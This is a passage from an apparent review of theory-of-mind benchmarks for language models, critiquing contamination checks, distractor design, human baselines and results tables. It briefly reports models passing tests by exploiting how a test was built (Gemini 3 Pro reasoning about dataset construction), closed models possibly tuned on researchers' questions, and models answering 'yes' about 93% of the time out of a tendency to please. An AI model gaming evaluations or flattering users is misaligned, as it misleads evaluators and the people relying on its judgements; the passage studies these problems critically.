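A model may also have seen the conversations before. To check this, Chan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the name of the dataset and the opening messages from each of 100 CaSiNo dialogues, then asked for the exact next message. Neither model reproduced any of these messages. In the printed example, a camper who has asked for firewood to keep a grandmother warm must say what their group needs least. The real camper offered to trade away water, while GPT-4 chose food and ChatGPT chose hiking equipment, which was not among the supplies. Both models also failed when asked to produce a CaSiNo dialogue with its strategy labels.

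Chan and colleagues ran two similar tests for XToM on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in five languages. They asked each model for an example from the benchmark and its answer, 100 times in each language. They also gave the models the first sentence of 100 different items and asked for the next sentence. People then checked the responses for matches with the benchmark.

| Matches per 100 attempts, across models and languages | NegotiationToM | FANToM | ToMi |
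|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an example | 0 | 0 | 9 to 36 |
| Continue from the first sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 to 12 |

NegotiationToM produced no matches in 2,000 attempts, but 1,600 of those attempts used translations that Chan and colleagues had only just made, so no model could have memorised them from earlier training data. The comparison with ToMi is also uneven, because the campers' messages in NegotiationToM are much harder to predict than ToMi's stories. Those stories repeat a few short sentence patterns, so a model that has learned the patterns can produce a match without remembering a particular story.

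More importantly, a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Training on a conversation once may lead the model to assign a higher probability to its wording and outcome without enabling it to reproduce the exact words. A model may also have been trained on the campsite dialogues from a page that never mentions CaSiNo or NegotiationToM, so including the name in the prompt would not help it recall them. Chan and colleagues themselves note that nobody can settle the question unless developers publish their training data.

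Memorising the dialogues would not necessarily raise a model's score. The correct answer for an early round depends only on what the speakers have said by then, so a model that remembered the rest of the conversation might fill in a ranking too soon and lose the mark. Knowing the published strategy labels would help more directly with the intention questions.

A better check would compare scores on the old dialogues with scores on new ones collected in the same way. If a model did much better on the old dialogues and people found both sets equally hard, memorization would be a likely reason. Generating new dialogue is cheaper, but the new items can also end up in training data. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that companies can update a closed model using the questions researchers send it, so that it passes those questions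 without reasoning any better. They recommend testing models that are openly available and no longer change.

### Training on negotiations and testing on generated chats

If the negotiation questions require a general skill, training on them should help models with other theory-of-mind tests. Chan and colleagues checked this with three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each on the translated ToMi stories, the translated negotiation questions or both, then tested it on belief questions from FANToM, whose conversations a language model wrote.

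Training on either set improved accuracy by around 10 to 50%, and training on both generally worked best. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the strongest results, reaching 51.57% in Chinese after training on both. Chan and colleagues suggest that varied theory-of-mind training has complementary benefits.

One explanation is a shared skill, since both the negotiation questions and FANToM require a model to keep speakers apart and remember who said what. Another is the shared format, in which a model reads a passage and chooses from a list of answers. Small models often lose marks by answering in the wrong form, and almost any multiple-choice training could correct that. ToMi training also helped, which fits either explanation.

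The content of the negotiation labels makes a shared understanding of false beliefs a less likely explanation for the improvement. A model that learned to copy the partner's expressed preference would often be wrong about a FANToM character who left and missed part of the conversation. The gain therefore probably came from the format or from better speaker tracking.

Researchers could test whether the belief questions in particular improve performance on FANToM by training another copy of each model on factual questions about the same negotiations, in the same format. If that copy improved just as much, the belief questions would have helped no more than factual questions did.

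### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because some take the term to mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others take it to mean that the model reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

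A model might answer a belief question by copying the partner's desire. This may not matter for some purposes, such as summarising a negotiation for a mediator, where the answers only need to be correct. It matters more when conditions change, for example when one negotiator has missed a message and copying no longer works.

Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Hu and colleagues call the extra abilities that a test requires "auxiliary task demands". Their example is Ullman's popcorn stories, in which a model could fail because it does not infer that people can see through transparent plastic. Later research found that people also do worse on such altered stories, although models did much worse.

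All three dialogue benchmarks make demands of this kind. NegotiationToM requires a model to work out a missing item by elimination and to follow the annotators' rules for Not Given. In ToMATO, a model has to match a thought to the right moment, so it can understand a character well and still choose a thought from two messages earlier. PersuasiveToM requires a model to sort a persuader's intentions into six categories from a well-known theory of persuasion. The models scored 39% to 46% on that task, and people scored 78%. In one example, a character praises Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering that he was offering benefits rather than presenting the trip as unique or scarce. Both readings are reasonable, so this answer is poor evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood him.

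Dialogue, whether written by people or models, has one advantage over stories on this measure. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers turn an acted scene into text, the narrator's wording can give unintended hints. For example, a story that introduces a label with "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. The campers and the ToMATO characters communicated only in writing, so a model can read the same messages they did, without a narrator.

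## Whether inferred mental states predict what speakers do next

People use theory of mind to predict what others will do, so an accurate label of what a negotiator wants or believes should help predict the negotiator's next move. Testing the labels this way doesn't depend on annotators agreeing, because the transcript records what the negotiator did next.

A speaker's next move can be misleading evidence of whether an inferred mental state is correct. A camper who wants firewood most may hide the fact, so a reader who correctly infers that preference may predict the wrong move. A reader who mistakes a bluff about firewood for a real preference may still correctly predict that the speaker will keep asking for firewood.

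### Adding desire and belief labels to the prompt

To show that their labels were useful, Chan and colleagues asked six models which of the ten CaSiNo strategies a speaker was using in a particular utterance. They gave the models the dialogue alone, then added both speakers' labelled rankings.

| | Micro F1, dialogue only | Micro F1, labels added | Macro F1, dialogue only | Macro F1, labels added |
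|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13.13 | 18.61 | 10.53 | 15.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.70 | 25.94 | 18.41 | 21.18 |
| Claude 1.3 | 21.77 | 26.95 | 18.52 | 23.35 |
| Claude 2.1 | 27.12 | 34.56 | 24.48 | 30.02 |
| ChatGPT | 23.42 | 28.99 | 18.44 | 25.93 |
| GPT-4 | 26.31 | 32.71 | 23.86 | 29.77 |

Every model improved, but the task was to classify an utterance quoted in the prompt, not to predict it. The printed example also includes the partner's reply.

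The prompt with labels also tells the model to imagine being the speaker and leaves out an instruction to answer without explanation. That omission could matter a lot, because letting GPT-4 reason before answering the closely related intention questions raised its micro F1 from 29.84% to 34.90%, an increase equal to most of its gain here. How much the labels contributed on their own is therefore unknown.

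The scores are also low. Without the labels, every model scored below the micro F1 of about 28% that it would get by always answering Non-strategic. The macro F1 gains are better evidence of improvement.

Even if the labels caused the whole gain, they may have worked only as a summary. Annotators wrote them after reading the same dialogue, so a perfect reader could infer them from the text. For example, when every place in both rankings is Not Given, the conversation has probably just begun and small talk is likely. A model can use that clue without inferring what either speaker wants. Researchers could test this by replacing the labels with a neutral summary of the same length, or with labels from another dialogue at the same stage.

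### Forecasting from a profile of mental states

*DialToM* tests prediction more directly, although its dialogues are not negotiations over goods. It uses 5,943 excerpts, mostly of around 200 words, from three collections of human conversations: 133 counselling sessions, 1,300 emotional-support chats and 1,017 attempts to persuade somebody to donate to charity.

Each excerpt has six inference questions about the beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other speaker of the client, support seeker or potential donor. For each question, the model reads the excerpt and picks one of four descriptions. GPT-4o wrote all four, with instructions to make the first as accurate as possible and the others "wrong but confusion inducing".

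In the forecasting task, the model sees the six correct descriptions but not the conversation, and has to choose which of four short pieces of dialogue comes next. The researchers hid the conversation so that models couldn't pick a continuation just because it stayed on topic.

Twenty-two paid verifiers checked a sample of the questions. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.88 to 0.92 for inference but 0.45 to 0.68 for forecasting. The researchers kept 999 of 1,200 inference questions and 523 of 1,000 forecasting questions. They report keeping 54.3% of the forecasting questions, which is the average of the rates for the three kinds of dialogue. They then tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier.

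The table shows the percentage of correct answers for counselling, emotional support and persuasion, in that order. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Inference | Forecasting | Forecasting, easy distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 / 99 / 99 | 83 / 80 / 87 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 / 97 / 95 | 38 / 29 / 20 | 95 / 95 / 68 |
| GPT-5 | 93 / 95 / 95 | 15 / 16 / 17 | 95 / 92 / 62 |
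| GPT-4.1 | 93 / 94 / 94 | 6 / 13 / 11 | 91 / 91 / 64 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 / 98 / 99 | 10 / 12 / 10 | 93 / 88 / 62 |
| Mistral 24B | 61 / 69 / 74 | 6 / 5 / 8 | 86 / 83 / 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 / 27 / 35 | 7 / 17 / 10 | 75 / 67 / 50 |
| Lay people | 32 / 24 / 24 | Not tested | Not tested |

Twelve of the 14 models averaged below 25% on forecasting, including several that scored above 90% on inference. The researchers concluded that most models can identify mental states but have a "profound" deficit in using them, and that Gemini 3 Pro's results show the deficit can be overcome.

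### Why most models scored below chance

GPT-4.1 answered 8 of the 136 counselling questions correctly. A model that could not use the profiles and simply guessed would get about a quarter right, or about 34, so GPT-4.1 must have been systematically choosing wrong answers rather than guessing.

How the researchers produced the options suggests a reason. In a footnote, they attribute all the options to GPT-4o, but their prompt shows that they gave it the correct continuation and asked only for alternatives. In two of the printed examples, one option also appears word for word in a transcript elsewhere in the paper. The right answer therefore seems to come from real conversation, and the three wrong ones from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's characters tend to state their feelings more neatly than real speakers, who hesitate and wander, so a model may rate the invented dialogue as a better match for the profile.

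In one counselling example, the client thinks drinking is risky but hard to avoid socially, and wants to fit in with friends. In the real continuation, the counsellor asks whether alcohol makes it easier to spend time with friends, and the client answers, "I guess, I mean, since it's just there." In one of the invented continuations, the counsellor asks whether peer pressure makes it hard to say no, and the client says it sometimes does. The invented continuation fits the client's beliefs and wishes at least as well as the real one.

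The persuasion example is even harder. The profile describes somebody who thinks well of Save the Children and will donate $1, and in all four continuations both speakers praise the charity. The real continuation is probably the one that mentions coin collections at a childhood church, because the donor had just said they had heard of the charity since they were very young. A reader could work this out from the conversation but not from the profile, which doesn't mention the donor's childhood.

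The researchers also tried easier distractors taken at random from other dialogues. Scores rose sharply, and they concluded that the original distractors had stopped models from relying on topic. But the change probably also removed the difference between human and GPT-4o writing, so either effect could explain the higher scores. The persuasion results are the most informative because every persuasion dialogue is about donating to charity, which makes topic less useful as a clue. Models still got 50% to 69% of these right, so they seem to have used some information from the profiles.

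Another experiment also suggests that the weaker models could use the profiles. The researchers replaced each profile with a contradictory one and added "None of the Above" as the correct answer. Mistral 24B, one of the worst forecasters, chose it 97% to 99% of the time, but almost never chose it when given the original profiles and the same extra option. The model could evidently detect a clash between a profile and a continuation, at least an obvious one.

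Low scores may still partly reflect a lack of ability. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 27.9% to 65.0% when it could also read the earlier conversation, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5%. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-5 lacks the necessary reasoning. A preference for GPT-4o's writing could also explain GPT-5's low score, since the distractors GPT-4o wrote were unchanged. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the real continuation would put all four options in the same style and help separate the two explanations.

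Gemini 3 Pro's success may also partly reflect reasoning about how the test was made. One printed reasoning trace describes how such datasets are usually built, including that the profile often "represents the *interpretation* of the correct conversation segment". The model then searches for the option whose wording matches the profile, which is a sensible way to pass the test.

Giving Gemini's reasoning to Mistral 24B raised its counselling score from 5.88% to 60%, while GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. The researchers had removed references to the answer letters from the reasoning, but not every quotation from the options. One trace includes the client's words "Um, okay, so my asthma" as the deciding clue. Mistral could have found that line among the options without following the argument, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned to reason about people.

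### What the human scores can support

The lay people's scores of 24% to 32% on inference are questionable because the researchers had selected workers who scored at least 80% on a qualifying test of the same kind. The verifiers, who came from the same crowdsourcing platform, also agreed closely about these questions.

When the lay participants were wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong option. The researchers attribute this to well-made distractors. However, if somebody had shuffled the options without updating the answer key, people who understood the questions would also agree with each other, and they would match the key about a quarter of the time. Participants copying from each other could also explain the pattern. Until somebody checks for these problems, the scores are poor evidence that models infer mental states better than ordinary people do.

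The evidence that people can do the forecasting task comes from 20 counselling questions. A licensed counsellor got all 20 right (95% confidence interval: 83% to 100%). One of the researchers, with long experience of assessing such dialogues, got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody ran the same check on the emotional support or persuasion questions. A counsellor may also recognise what a real session sounds like, which would help them pick out the real transcript from three invented ones.

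### Knowing a mental state without applying it

Stories provide clearer evidence that a model can recognise a mental state and still fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small models on SimpleToM. Each SimpleToM story comes with three questions, which ask about a character's mental state, what the character will do, and a judgement of the behaviour.

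Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions, which is worse than guessing because each question has two options. When the researchers reminded it of the character's mental state, its behaviour score rose to 63.2%. The model could nearly always infer that state, so much of the problem was failing to apply it without a reminder. The labels that Chan and colleagues added to their prompts may have helped in the same way.

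The gap depends heavily on the test. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the models' scores on the two kinds of question differed by less than 9 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through several scenes, Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about how mental states change than on questions about what they are. Help with one use of a mental state may not help with another. Showing Llama an answered question about the same story raised its behaviour score to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

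### Predicting the next move in film recommendations

A fairer comparison between understanding a move and predicting one would use the same answer options for both. *RecToM*, by Li, Shi and Deng, comes close to this, using 336 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Some of its 20,524 questions are about what a speaker intends by an utterance, and others are about what strategy the speaker will use next. Both kinds have five options for the recommender and four for the person seeking a film. More than one option can be correct, and an answer counts only if it includes all the correct options and no others.

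| Correct answers (%), recommender / seeker | Current intention | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.31 / 82.74 | 87.44 / 85.18 |
| GPT-4o | 40.45 / 64.22 | 24.07 / 49.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.26 / 59.32 | 26.84 / 48.02 |
| Average of five models | 41.13 / 55.77 | 20.54 / 30.59 |
| Guessing | 3.23 / 6.67 | 3.23 / 6.67 |

The models did much worse at prediction, while people did slightly better. Some drop is natural, because the model can see the utterance in one task and has to predict it in the other. The human prediction scores are surprisingly high for the same reason, since even an attentive listener often can't tell whether someone will explain a recommendation or ask another question. Li and colleagues don't explain who the test participants were or how much of each conversation the participants saw.

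Conversations about films may be easier to predict than most, and the way these were selected makes them more predictable still. In 253 of the 336, the seeker turns down one film and later accepts another. Testing a program that used only the previous strategy and the position in the conversation would show how well these patterns alone predict what speakers do next.

The benchmark also includes yes-or-no questions about whether a given strategy would be effective. Models averaged about 35% on these, compared with over 96% for people. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to a tendency to please, since the models answered yes about 93% of the time. The error rates imply that the correct answer was no for roughly 69% of the questions, so always answering yes would score about 31% and always answering no about 69%. The low scores therefore mainly reflect the models' tendency to answer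 yes and are weak evidence about whether they understood the speakers.

RecToM shows that models find predicting a move harder than interpreting one, but it doesn't show why. A model may have misunderstood the seeker, or it may have understood the seeker and drawn the wrong conclusion. Cui and Lin could distinguish these failures in BOND because BOND reported a belief along with each action.

### Training a model on the negotiation labels

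*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses the NegotiationToM labels to study what happens inside a model. It aims to close the gap between identifying what a partner wants and acting on it. In its opening example, a model correctly identifies that its partner wants firewood, then offers water.

Researchers ran two copies of the same small model. The first copy read a negotiation. The researchers inserted its activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, into the second copy, which had not seen the negotiation. They then asked the second copy about the speakers' mental states. If it could answer, the activations must have contained the necessary information.

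Llama 3 8B scored 39.8% on the first speaker's desire when it read the dialogue normally. When a second copy of the model was given the first copy's activations instead, it scored 40.8% with those from layer 2, 22.4% with layer 10 and 2.4% with layer 24. Li and colleagues concluded that early layers hold most of the information about mental states. Alternatively, early activations may still be close to the original words, so the second copy could do the inference itself. Simple classifiers, which can do little reasoning of their own, also found the most information in early layers. This is better evidence, but a classifier might succeed just by detecting words such as "firewood" and "need".

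The researchers then trained small sets of extra weights in the early layers of the copy that read the dialogue, so that the other copy's answers would match the labels. They used the two copies to write the next message in 100 negotiations, and three graduate students scored the messages from 0 to 1.

| | Reasoning about mental states | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
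| Llama 3 8B, all layers trained on the labels | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.140 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all layers trained on the labels | 0.235 | 0.505 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CoSToM | 0.565 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

Unlike the other studies, this one changed a model's representation of a dialogue and then examined the model's next message. The higher scores suggest that the labels contain information useful for conversation. However, the largest gains are in reasoning about mental states, where a message gets full marks only if it uses explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." and can get zero if it has no psychological wording. A camper who infers that the partner needs water and offers all of it, without stating the inference, could therefore score badly.

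The strategy scores depend less on such phrases. On these, CoSToM clearly beat the untrained models, but for Llama it scored only 0.035 higher than training every layer. When GPT-5.1 did the scoring, training every layer scored slightly higher, 0.576 to 0.571. CoSToM's lead over training every layer was larger for Qwen. Even the strategy scores reward balanced proposals and cooperative language, and nobody played the negotiations to the end to measure how many points the models would earn.

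The training and test data may also overlap. Li and colleagues used 1,335 examples for training, 334 for validation and 711 for testing, which add up to the 2,380 truncated dialogues in NegotiationToM. They don't say whether they kept all the pieces of each negotiation in the same set. If they didn't, the model may have trained on later rounds of the negotiations in the test set.

### From watching to taking part

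CaSiNo could support a better test of prediction without invented distractors, because there are only 64 ways to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood between two people. Researchers could hide everything after a given message and ask a model to predict the division that the speaker will propose next. They could compare its predictions from the dialogue alone with those it makes when also given the annotators' labels, the assigned rankings or labels from an unrelated dialogue. If the annotators' labels helped no more than unrelated ones, they would add little. If the assigned rankings helped more than the annotators' labels, speakers' private preferences would be shaping their offers in ways that the annotators had missed.

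The model would still be an observer, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark. It would never have to decide whether to ask about the partner's needs or risk revealing its own, and a wrong guess would have no consequences for it. Negotiators can also change the behaviour they are trying to predict. If a camper expects the partner to demand firewood and offers some first, the partner may never make the demand.

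Testing these skills requires having a model bargain with people. Researchers could ask the model privately what its partner wants, check the answer against the partner's assigned ranking, and see whether its next offer gives up items that are worth more to the partner than to the model. In some negotiations, they could also give the model a corrected ranking partway through, as Cui and Lin did with BOND, and see whether its offers change.
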